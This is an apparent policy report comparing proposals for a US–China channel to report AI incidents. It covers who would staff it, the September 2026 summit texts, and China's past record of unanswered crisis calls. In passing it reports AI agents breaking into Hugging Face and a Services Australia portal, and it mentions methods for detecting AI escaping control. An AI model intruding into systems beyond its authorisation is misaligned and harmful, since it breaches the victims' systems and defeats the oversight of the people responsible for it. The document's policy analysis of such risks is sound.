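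They also expect American critics to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both want it about equally. As evidence that both do, they cite the Trump administration's stronger oversight of frontier models after Mythos. They also cite China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi's mention of "technological loss of control". This evidence shows that both governments fear AI accidents at home, but not yet that either believes it needs the other's help to handle one.

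### Who would staff each end

The Asia Society analysis raises doubts about every agency that Karson and Koh suggest. It mainly argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical skill, national-security authority, diplomatic reach and access to the top leaders. Without one, it warns, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process".

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other US agency. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Its staff would therefore probably ask for clearance before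 telling Beijing about an accident at an American lab, which would use up much of the time Karson and Koh hope to save.

The National Security Agency has more influence and plenty of AI expertise, but the Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency should take part in the opening talks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, is a less obvious candidate. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for knowledge that could help spread nuclear weapons.

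China's Foreign Ministry would be the natural place to send a diplomatic message, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The CAC is better connected. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it, so the Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly. This supports an alternative Karson and Koh mention, in which the CAC would lead.

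The CAC is both a party organ and a state agency, and Karson and Koh recommend that it take part as a state agency. That would make the arrangement look more conventional, but the same people would still run the CAC. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and American officials might hesitate to send details of a security failure to an office with those ties.

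CAISI also lacks an obvious technical counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its backers unveiled in February 2025, is a network of universities and institutes. It doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do.

The 2024 Geneva meeting shows why it matters who takes part, though accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. The Asia Society's analysis also blames generalist diplomats and White House staff on the American side. In both accounts, White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, so the disagreement is mainly about whether those officials counted as technical experts. If the governments name specific people for an incident channel, each can check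 before a crisis that its counterparts have the right knowledge.

### Meetings before a crisis line

Godek and Elmgren propose starting with a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID). Each government would appoint a representative to lead it, as they did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the high-level talks the two countries held each year from 2009 to 2016. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, covering both military and non-military AI. The governments would set up the dialogue in phases.

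These meetings would produce an emergency procedure and shared definitions. It makes sense to settle the definitions first, because an official can't follow a rule to report a "loss of control" until both sides agree on what the phrase means. Godek and Elmgren also rely on the precedent of the maritime safety talks.

The most valuable part of AIRID may be the seat it gives to companies, which usually have the first evidence of an AI incident. But a company might not want to describe its security failures in front of foreign officials and its competitors.

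Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking. Steve Kelly had seen some of the benefits a few months earlier, in April 2026, when he traveled to Shanghai and Beijing with Elmgren and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, to discuss loss of control over AI systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report in *Ahead of Beijing* that some of their most substantive conversations happened in hallways, over meals and in private meetings. Kelly presented a method for detecting early signs that an AI system is escaping control, which IST had adapted from intelligence work. Officials who had already compared such signs would be more likely to take an alert seriously. However, the three Americans went as private researchers, and Chinese counterparts may speak less freely to the US government.

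Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organization GovAI, is more skeptical of hotlines. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in a politically sensitive incident, as the Defense Telephone Link did in 2023. Kimmel would start with a working group on one or two subjects, where officials would describe incidents they had seen and the lessons they drew. Closer cooperation could follow.

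Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on their value and the chance of real progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny, and Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts.

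Another reason to start with meetings is that the two governments may use the same words differently. Kimmel notes that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. A notification rule that used this phrase would fail the first time the two governments disagreed about whether it covered an incident.

MacCarthy and Schonander also put meetings first but expect the least from them. They propose "parallel" action instead of negotiation, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Neither government would make its safety measures depend on the other's. Their example is the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for this policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.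 Similarly, each government could name an emergency contact for AI incidents without waiting for the other to agree on rules.

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published in May 2026 before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) endorsed a call for official communication channels on AI risks and wanted government technical experts to conduct the talks.

### Information-sharing, attribution and red lines

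Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the call that they endorsed. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Hass, Chan proposes non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse, and formal and informal emergency channels. The guidelines would make it harder for attackers to pick whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. The shared information could include examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behavior, and the suspected aims and types of attackers.

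This would give a channel regular work, as arms control treaties did for the Washington–Moscow centers. It would also be risky, because a prompt that defeated one company's safeguards might defeat another's. Companies would want to fix the weakness before anyone sent the prompt abroad. Describing an attacker's methods would be safer than sharing the exact text.

Hass and Chan want an emergency channel to help the two sides "clarify attribution" during an attack and perhaps coordinate their response. Karson and Koh's IAPS proposal excludes attribution because they fear that accusations would ruin a technical channel. Hass and Chan's version addresses the danger of misattribution more directly, but it would require governments to reveal evidence they usually classify and to accept some from a rival they suspect. The IAPS version is easier to agree on, but it leaves the most dangerous question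 to another forum that may be closed at the time.

Triolo's "crisis management mechanism" goes further. Its red lines would cover biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, and use by third parties or non-state actors, as well as cyber operations and model theft. The main benefit would be that an official who saw a line crossed would know to call. But red lines could discourage honest warnings. If an American military system malfunctioned and crossed one, reporting the accident would mean admitting a violation.

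MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Others are pressing for more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to produce agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They expect Beijing to see any pressure over its open-source models as a way to hold back its industry. If Chinese officials thought an incident channel was a step toward such limits, they would have a reason to stay away.

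Some Americans fear limits on their own companies. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports crisis management channels but warns against signing anything enforceable. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. The warning applies more to Triolo's red lines than to a hotline, which wouldn't limit what anyone builds.

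Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed any AI channel with Beijing. He told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought that cooperation would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Theft is a serious concern for a channel about technical failures. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts to avoid politics, but a rival laboratory would want those facts most. A notification form would need to describe an incident's effects and how to contain it without explaining how the model works.

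### Chinese proposals and their conditions

Xiao prefers to start with contact points because neither government has built the capacity for anything more elaborate. The contacts would handle major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, failures that affect critical infrastructure, and notices of AI vulnerabilities. A joint technical working group would also meet regularly. Xiao criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which has let Washington shape most of the discussion.

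Xiao also wants Washington and Beijing to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. American authors tend to treat these as a separate matter. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, as would Kimmel, who would leave them to existing economic channels. Chinese officials could still react to a new restriction even if the agenda excluded the subject. Beijing canceled the maritime safety talks because of Taiwan, which was never on their agenda.

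*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in the newsletter AI Safety in China in May 2026, collects other Chinese views. It cautions that these experts don't speak for the government, though they help shape the debate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets out the fullest conditions. She supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning if the arrangement is reciprocal, limited in scope and open to other countries.

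Cai uses "reciprocity" to mean that both sides should exchange information on incidents, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes. China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. Karson and Koh's notification form could face this objection, since the OECD and Georgetown are Western institutions and China is not an OECD member. The two governments could address the objection by also drawing on China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The version that Chinese standards bodies issued in September 2025 grades risks and covers misuse and loss of control. The Asia Society's analysis calls it a natural reference document for technical talks.

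Cai and the Americans mean different things by bounded scope. Karson and Koh want a narrow channel to keep political disputes out. Cai worries that Washington will use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her fairly long list of suitable subjects includes cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, critical infrastructure, and red lines for AI in nuclear command.

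Openness to other countries is the hardest condition to reconcile with an emergency line. Cai wants developing countries included so that AI governance isn't limited to a few powers. Karson and Koh want only two parties at first because a small group is easier to coordinate, though they would allow others to join later. A possible compromise is to discuss definitions and standards in a wider forum and keep the emergency contacts bilateral. A third country could still fairly complain if an AI system was attacking it and Washington and Beijing discussed the attack without telling it.

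Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua University, also wants red lines for AI in nuclear command because he considers a total ban unrealistic. Like Triolo, he would use them to define dangerous conduct in advance, but he focuses on nuclear weapons.

American and Chinese security experts in a joint dialogue similarly warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions. The proposals listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* include keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks, and setting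 up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. If governments would have only minutes, officials would need to staff the hotline and prepare message formats beforehand.

Fred Teng, who leads the America China Public Affairs Institute and is not a mainland scholar, made his proposal in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reports that Teng wants emergency channels for use when someone attacks critical systems with AI, and wants the two governments to share information about threats to hospitals and power grids. He emphasizes attacks, while Xiao's contacts would also handle accidents. Teng told the newspaper that "cooperation is not a concession." The article is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, but it suggests that the idea was acceptable enough to print.

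### How the designs compare

The table below sets out the main designs.

| Proposal | Scope | When officials would use it | Staff | Existing lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruhl | Civilian and military AI | After accidents or strange behavior, and perhaps before training runs and military deployments | Left open | Use them or add a new one |
| Karson and Koh | Malfunction, misuse, theft and loss of control, without attribution | When an incident urgently endangers life or property on a large scale, plus routine exchanges | State Department and CAISI; Foreign Ministry and CAC | Add a civilian line |
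| Godek and Elmgren | Civilian and military AI | At regular meetings, which would also produce notification procedures | Appointed representatives, technical officials and companies | Adapt defense channels for military AI in the physical world |
| Hass and Chan | Misuse and AI-related crises, including attribution | During a live crisis or attack | Left open | Add formal and informal channels |
| Xiao | Safety incidents, cyber events and vulnerabilities | When a major incident or unexpected model behavior occurs | Contact points in relevant agencies | Add contacts, then formalize them |
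| MacCarthy and Schonander | Testing and reducing a short list of model risks | At regular meetings, with urgent contact in between | Technical experts with senior officials | Start a separate technical exchange |

None of these proposals specifies whether the channel should carry voice or text. Karson and Koh come closest by proposing a standard notification form, which implies a written message. Text would suit technical details better, but Chan's informal channels could add a phone call between people who already know each other.

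The difference in triggers is more important. Karson and Koh's high threshold would probably have excluded the agent that broke into Hugging Face, while Xiao's, which includes unexpected behavior by a frontier model, would have covered it. With a low threshold, officials would get practice and might catch a problem early, but companies would have to reveal more. Karson and Koh's routine exchanges could provide some of the same benefits if officials used them to discuss smaller incidents.

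### A new line, an old line or a dialogue

Supporters of extending an existing line argue that Washington and Beijing could add AI to the Defense Telephone Link with a one-sentence agreement, without creating an office or choosing a host. Advocates of a new line reply that such an agreement would not put anyone who understands AI on the calls. They also expect that a civilian accident would look more threatening if the news came from the Pentagon.

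Chinese leaders declined calls in 1999 and 2023 because they were angry, and a defender of the existing lines could argue that a new line would run into the same problem. Ruhl acknowledges this history but concludes that Beijing's record of ignoring crisis lines gives the two countries more reason to build a shared culture of using them. That is a good argument for practice, but it is less clear why practice requires a new line, unless the new line has routine work that the old ones lack.

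Advocates of meetings say a hotline is of little use until both sides know what its messages mean. The slow start of the 2015 cyber hotline supports them, since the presidents promised it before officials had settled any procedures. But the work was slow even though officials met regularly while they were doing it.

The best argument against the meetings-first view is what happened in August 2022. Beijing canceled talks but, as Karson and Koh point out, never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link. They think the cancellations made the link useless in practice, and they may be right. But a line that is still formally open can be used again as soon as someone answers a call, while restarting a canceled dialogue takes a political decision. An emergency contact should therefore not depend on the next meeting taking place.

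Godek and Elmgren partly avoid the choice by leaving incidents such as stray drones to the defense channels and the rest to AIRID. This makes sense when officials know what they are dealing with. But if an unidentified AI agent were moving through a Chinese military network, officials might not know whether it came from the Pentagon, a company or a criminal. They would need one number to call, and the office that answered would have to be required to pass the message on.

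The three approaches are easier to combine than their advocates' arguments suggest. Elmgren helped write both the plan for a new line and the plan for AIRID, and Karson and Koh say that notification could sit within or alongside an official dialogue. The remaining dispute is about which should come first. Xiao's contact points have an advantage here because the two governments could exchange names and test the contacts within days, then use regular meetings to work out definitions and forms. Asia Society expects any fuller arrangement to take at least one or two years.

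## The channel agreed in September 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. American officials proposed an alert system on September 20, and the US and Chinese governments announced an AI channel on September 25 and 26. They published no rules for it, and in early December it was still unclear whether anyone could use it.

### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

Official US–China talks on AI lapsed after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, and interest in them revived with the Mythos announcement in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at the Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments. The White House described the summit's wider aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability"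 based on fairness and reciprocity. The Chinese government later used almost the same phrase to explain why it wanted to keep talking about AI.

In July Reuters reported that the talks would probably happen shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The officials would discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competing over them. The talks would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

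In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but by September he was proposing instead that the two governments tell each other about incidents. Beijing could accept this more easily, because a rule about who may have a powerful model would be awkward for a country whose developers give most of their models away.

Bessent announced the proposal on Sunday, September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any activity that crosses borders. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined him at the briefing, much of which was about tariffs.

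The Chinese account was vaguer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, described candid and constructive exchanges during trade consultations. ABC News noted that Xinhua gave no specifics about AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was already calling the notification mechanism an "initial outcome", but at that point only the Americans had described it, and they had called it a proposal.

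### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

Bessent and He are economic officials, and Beijing emphasized that their AI talks were part of the trade negotiations. Chinese state radio reported on September 27 that, just before Xi's visit, the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva meeting had come earlier, so "first" can only mean the first within the trade talks. The dialogue before the visit explains why both governments' summit texts refer to the "next" exchange, although they were announcing a new dialogue.

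One advantage of the arrangement is that the trade teams were already meeting and producing results, including a Board of Trade and a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Their leaders could also take a proposal straight to Trump and Xi, which the technical agencies probably could not do, according to the Asia Society's analysis. This probably helps explain the speed of the September agreement. The two leaders endorsed the channel within a week of Bessent's announcement.

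But trade negotiators are a poor choice to run an alert system. None of the main outside proposals put finance officials in charge, and a treasury has no special expertise in judging whether an escaped AI agent is dangerous. Running the channel through trade talks also ties AI to the disputes most likely to flare up. At the summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and the Americans were still complaining about supplies of rare earths. The dialogue that oversaw the 2015 cyber hotline seems to have lapsed around the time an earlier trade war began.

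The AI dialogue may not stay with the trade consultations. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of summit results, puts the trade consultations in its fifth item and AI in its seventh. It doesn't connect the two or name a ministry for the dialogue or the channel.

### Two texts

Trump and Xi did not issue a joint statement on AI. On September 25, before either government had published the summit's results, Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. At about 11:30 that night, the White House posted a fact sheet. About six hours later, in the late afternoon of September 26 in Beijing, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) was the first Chinese confirmation. The full Chinese list of results followed that evening.

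The table compares the two English texts. The American wording comes from the fact sheet as ChinaTechNews quoted it, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
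| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Status of the channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" it | The two sides "agree to establish" it |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording together. They differ slightly on timing. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing described it as still to be set up. One text said "by November", which allowed an earlier meeting, and the other said "in November". Both governments used the same verb for the channel and described it as something they had yet to create.

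More importantly, both texts omit parts of Bessent's proposal. He had proposed a *notification* mechanism, which suggests that an incident would oblige or at least prompt a government to send a message. The leaders agreed on a *communication* channel, which is only a means of sending one, so a government that said nothing about a serious accident would not be breaking the agreement. Bessent had also limited his proposal to incidents that could affect national security, but neither text sets any threshold. It isn't known which side wanted these changes, or whether the officials ran out of time.

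The Chinese-language version, which Chinese state radio summarized, uses the word *shijian* for "incident". *Shijian* can mean almost any event, deliberate or accidental, whereas *shigu* would have meant an accident. The channel could therefore be used to report an attack as well as a malfunction. That breadth is useful when nobody yet knows which has happened, but it doesn't help officials decide what to report.

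After its eight numbered items, the same Chinese list includes a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as ...". This is firmer than the commitment on the AI channel, for which neither text includes a promise of a written agreement. Neither text specifies which of the two arrangements would handle an accident with a military AI system.

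### "SI" and "AI"

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that the two leaders agreed on this term.

Chinese officials kept writing "AI". When a reporter asked about the American term on September 26, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson said that China took the US position seriously and respected the US wording, and that all sides could seek consensus as the technology developed. This was a polite way of declining to adopt the term. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted it.

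The difference will do little harm if officials on both sides know the terms are equivalent. But in most writing on AI, "superintelligence" means a machine far more capable than any human, so a Chinese duty officer receiving an alert about an "SI incident" might expect something much worse than a faulty software agent. The two governments could prevent this misunderstanding by agreeing on a form that lists types of incident in both languages and avoids the general term. The episode is more worrying as a sign of how they handle disagreement about what they have agreed, since within a day of the summit the White House was reporting a shared term that China did not use.

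### What Beijing wanted from the agreement

On September 28 a foreign reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether China was changing its position on AI cooperation and whether a bilateral arrangement could serve as a framework for governing AI worldwide. The reporter pointed out that China had long favored broad multilateral cooperation, including on ethical standards and human control, and had recently founded an international organization for that purpose. The reporter added that the United States preferred a narrower approach, limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties, and that the new channel looked more like the American approach. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, published the question in Chinese.

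Guo did not answer either question directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, then said that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue on AI and by other means. According to Xinhua, his reasons were that such exchanges would help AI develop in a way that benefits everyone and were part of building a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

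Guo's answer suggests that Beijing sees the bilateral talks as an addition to its multilateral policy rather than a concession. In Xinhua's report, he spoke of dialogue and exchange but did not mention the incident channel. The reporter had asked about global governance, so this answer alone doesn't show that China cares little about the channel. Still, the most detailed public descriptions of it have all come from American officials.

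The word "respect" was a Chinese priority. The White House's account of the May summit gave only fairness and reciprocity as the basis for the relationship, while the Chinese list in September put respect first. Diao Daming of Renmin University in Beijing told Chinese state radio that respect is a precondition for the relationship and covers each country's political system, development path and core interests. Diao said reciprocity means that one country can't enjoy all the rights while the other bears all the duties.

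Reciprocity could be difficult at first on an AI channel. Most of the accidents that companies disclosed in 2026 involved American models, so an honest exchange would probably have included many more American alerts than Chinese ones. Officials in Washington might then ask whether China had fewer accidents or was reporting fewer. Requiring both sides to report the same kinds of event would be fair, but it would not guarantee that they sent equal numbers of alerts.

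The leaders' reasons for wanting the channel also differed. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. Diao went further than Xi, saying the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI's pace and direction. Trump had resisted calls to slow development because he thought that would help China catch up. Both could accept a channel for incidents because it didn't require either country to slow down.

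### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan at a gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

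Exchanges about testing could give the channel some of the routine traffic that has kept other lines in use, and would bring in people who can interpret an alert. But Bessent presented testing as a subject for the dialogue and alerts as the channel's purpose, and did not say whether the same officials would handle both.

He tried to limit expectations. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him from CNBC as saying, "Our interests will not always coincide". According to the article, the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

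Bessent's description of the channel changed again between September, when he proposed notification of incidents that could affect national security, and November, when he spoke of alerts about "serious" ones. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he thought either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. If that paraphrase is accurate, his proposal would allow warnings without requiring them. A government could also warn about its own country's models only after someone had worked out whose model was responsible, which was the difficulty in the Hugging Face intrusion.

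A channel only for such warnings would also be no help to a victim that needed to ask whose agent had broken in. Nothing in the September texts forbids such a question, and the two governments may well intend to allow it. The rules would need to allow it explicitly, because an official who receives an unexpected question about an intrusion could easily take it for an accusation.

### What the governments have not published

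Berkowitz noticed the main gaps within hours of the White House announcement. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each side would give. By November 17, according to EconoTimes, the governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Four basic questions therefore have no public answer:

- Which office or official on each side sends and receives messages, and at what hours?
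- Which incidents must a government report, if any?
- How soon must it report them, and how soon must the other side reply?
- What must the receiving government do after an alert?

The Treasury has spoken publicly for the channel, but nobody has announced that it will host the American end. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng led the talks and the foreign ministry has answered questions about them, while the internet regulator, the CAC, knows more about the technology. An American official with an urgent warning would therefore have at least three possible recipients. It is also unknown whether the channel will carry voice, text or both.

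The Australian case shows most clearly that the channel's scope is unsettled. An OpenAI agent got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, so an official might well call the incident serious. But the channel is between the United States and China, and neither was the victim. Under Bessent's September wording, US officials might have decided that the breach did not affect national security in a way that concerned China. Under his November wording, they might have sent an alert, if only to warn that the same model could do the same thing elsewhere.

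A reporting deadline would be useful only if the governments also decided when it starts to run. OpenAI was so slow to disclose the Australian breach that the US government could have reported it within a day of learning about it and still told Beijing months late. To avoid this, each country would have to require its companies to report incidents promptly to their own government, and neither summit text mentions companies.

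A simple rule about acknowledgment would help, because the sender of an alert needs to know that a person has read it. Even the Defense Telephone Link has a target time for replies. The governments would also have to decide whether an alert may become public and whether sending one amounts to accepting blame. An official who feared another argument like the one over the Hainan letter would have a reason to delay an alert until the facts were clear and the lawyers were ready.

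Some of these rules may exist in private. Governments often keep crisis line details confidential, and publishing names and numbers would invite nuisance calls and hacking. Contact details can stay secret without harm as long as the right officials have them, but secrecy about thresholds is harder to justify because the companies that would supply most of the information have to know what to pass on.

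It is also not unusual for a channel to go ten weeks without published rules. The Defense Telephone Link operated for seven years before the two ministries wrote detailed rules for using it in a crisis. If the AI channel took as long to set up as the 2015 cyber hotline, it would open around the end of 2027.

### Where matters stood in early December

On November 11, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan. Bessent expected progress when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of November 18 and 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also presented the alert channel as a task for the Shenzhen dialogue.

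It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place, what the Shenzhen meeting added, or whether the channel has opened. More is known about the military talks held earlier that month, because both defense ministries confirmed that they had met and described what they discussed. A similar statement about the AI dialogue, naming the offices involved, would be the first good evidence of progress on the channel since the September texts.

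The leaders' next chance to discuss the channel is the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on December 14 and 15. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on December 5 that Trump had confirmed Xi would attend. The remarks by Trump that Interfax quoted did not mention AI. The two leaders could each name an office at the summit without first settling which incidents the offices should handle.

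## Why Chinese officials have left calls unanswered

Neither government has published a rule requiring anyone to answer an alert on the new AI channel, so the best guide to whether officials would answer is how they have treated calls in earlier crises. The table lists the best-documented attempts. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) is the source for the seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, is the source for the American diplomats' inquiries about the balloon in 2023.

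| Date | Caller | Line used | Time to a reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1999 | President Clinton | He offered a call, but the presidential line went unused | Six and a half days | Clinton expresses regret for the Belgrade bombing |
| April 1, 2001 | Ambassador Prueher | Phone calls to the Foreign Ministry | 10 to 12 hours | A first meeting about the Hainan collision |
| April 2001 | President George W. Bush | Phone, possibly the presidential line | No reply | Diplomats negotiate the crew's release |
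| March 2009 | US military officials | Phone, then diplomatic contacts | About 24 hours | The two militaries talk about the surrounded ship |
| 2016 | US Navy | Ship-to-ship radio | The Chinese crew acknowledges the messages | The crew ignores the request to return the drone |
| October 30, 2020 | General Milley | Defense Telephone Link | Unknown | Milley tells General Li that no attack is coming |
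| December 31, 2020 | The PLA | Defense channels | Eight days | Milley and Li talk again |
| August 2022 | Austin and Milley | Phone | No reply that week | No contact during the exercises around Taiwan |
| Early February 2023 | US diplomats | Diplomatic channels | Silence at first | Beijing shares information slowly |
| February 4, 2023 | Austin | Defense Telephone Link | Beijing declines | No call about the balloon |

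These cases don't show how often Chinese officials refuse calls, because the press seldom reports routine calls and, as Ruhl points out, governments classify most crisis communications. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* reports that the two militaries regularly use the Defense Telephone Link for ordinary business. Nearly all the accounts are American, and they don't always agree. The Pacific Forum paper says the silence after the Hainan collision lasted 24 hours, about twice as long as the American diplomats involved remembered.

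There is even less evidence about motives. China Leadership Monitor (2012) reported that there was very little detailed, reliable information on how Chinese leaders make decisions in a crisis, especially in informal discussions at the top. Scholars have had to infer the leaders' reasons from what Beijing did, what its military teaches and what Chinese experts write.

### Waiting for the leadership to decide

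One explanation is that the officials who would answer the phone lack the authority to say anything useful. Freeman and McFarland describe a system built to send orders down rather than information up, in which officials below the top have little power to decide. A junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could also be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials therefore wait for the top leaders to consult and agree on a response, which may take days. According to the Pacific Forum paper, the PLA can speak to a foreign military in a crisis only after Communist Party leaders approve the message.

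Chinese officials may also be slow to pass bad news up to their superiors. Victor Cha, a former US official now at a Washington think tank, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that nobody in the PLA wants to be the one who takes it to the top.

The route a message takes could add to the delay. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao said that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, reportedly receives messages on the defense hotlines first and then decides which military office should get them. If that is right, an American warning reaches the political center before it reaches naval commanders or computer network specialists.

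This explanation fits the first day after the Hainan collision, when officials had five conflicting reports and no agreed position. It also fits the duty staff who promised David Sedney they would check with their leaders but never called back. In 2009, American officials had to go through their embassy in Beijing and the Chinese Foreign Ministry to get a response about the ship, according to The Washington Times (2020).

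But Jiang Zemin did not need anyone's permission to talk to Clinton in 1999, and he took a call from Boris Yeltsin two days after the bombing. In 2023 the defense ministry explicitly refused and gave reasons, so someone had already made a decision.

Beijing can also delegate authority when it wants to. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes at least six lines along China's disputed border with India that let brigade and battalion commanders talk immediately. According to Zhao, an American space operations center can warn its Chinese counterparts that two satellites are about to collide without going through an embassy or the Foreign Ministry. These arrangements show that waiting for the leadership is a policy, and that Beijing has made exceptions to it for border clashes and a narrow technical danger.

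### Silence as a signal

A refusal can also be deliberate. Wang Xue, a South China Sea specialist at Nanjing University, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", according to the Jamestown analysis. Wang presents this as a way to prevent accidental escalation. The Pacific Forum paper argues that Beijing has a more aggressive purpose, using the delay to assign blame and waiting to negotiate until it has the most leverage.

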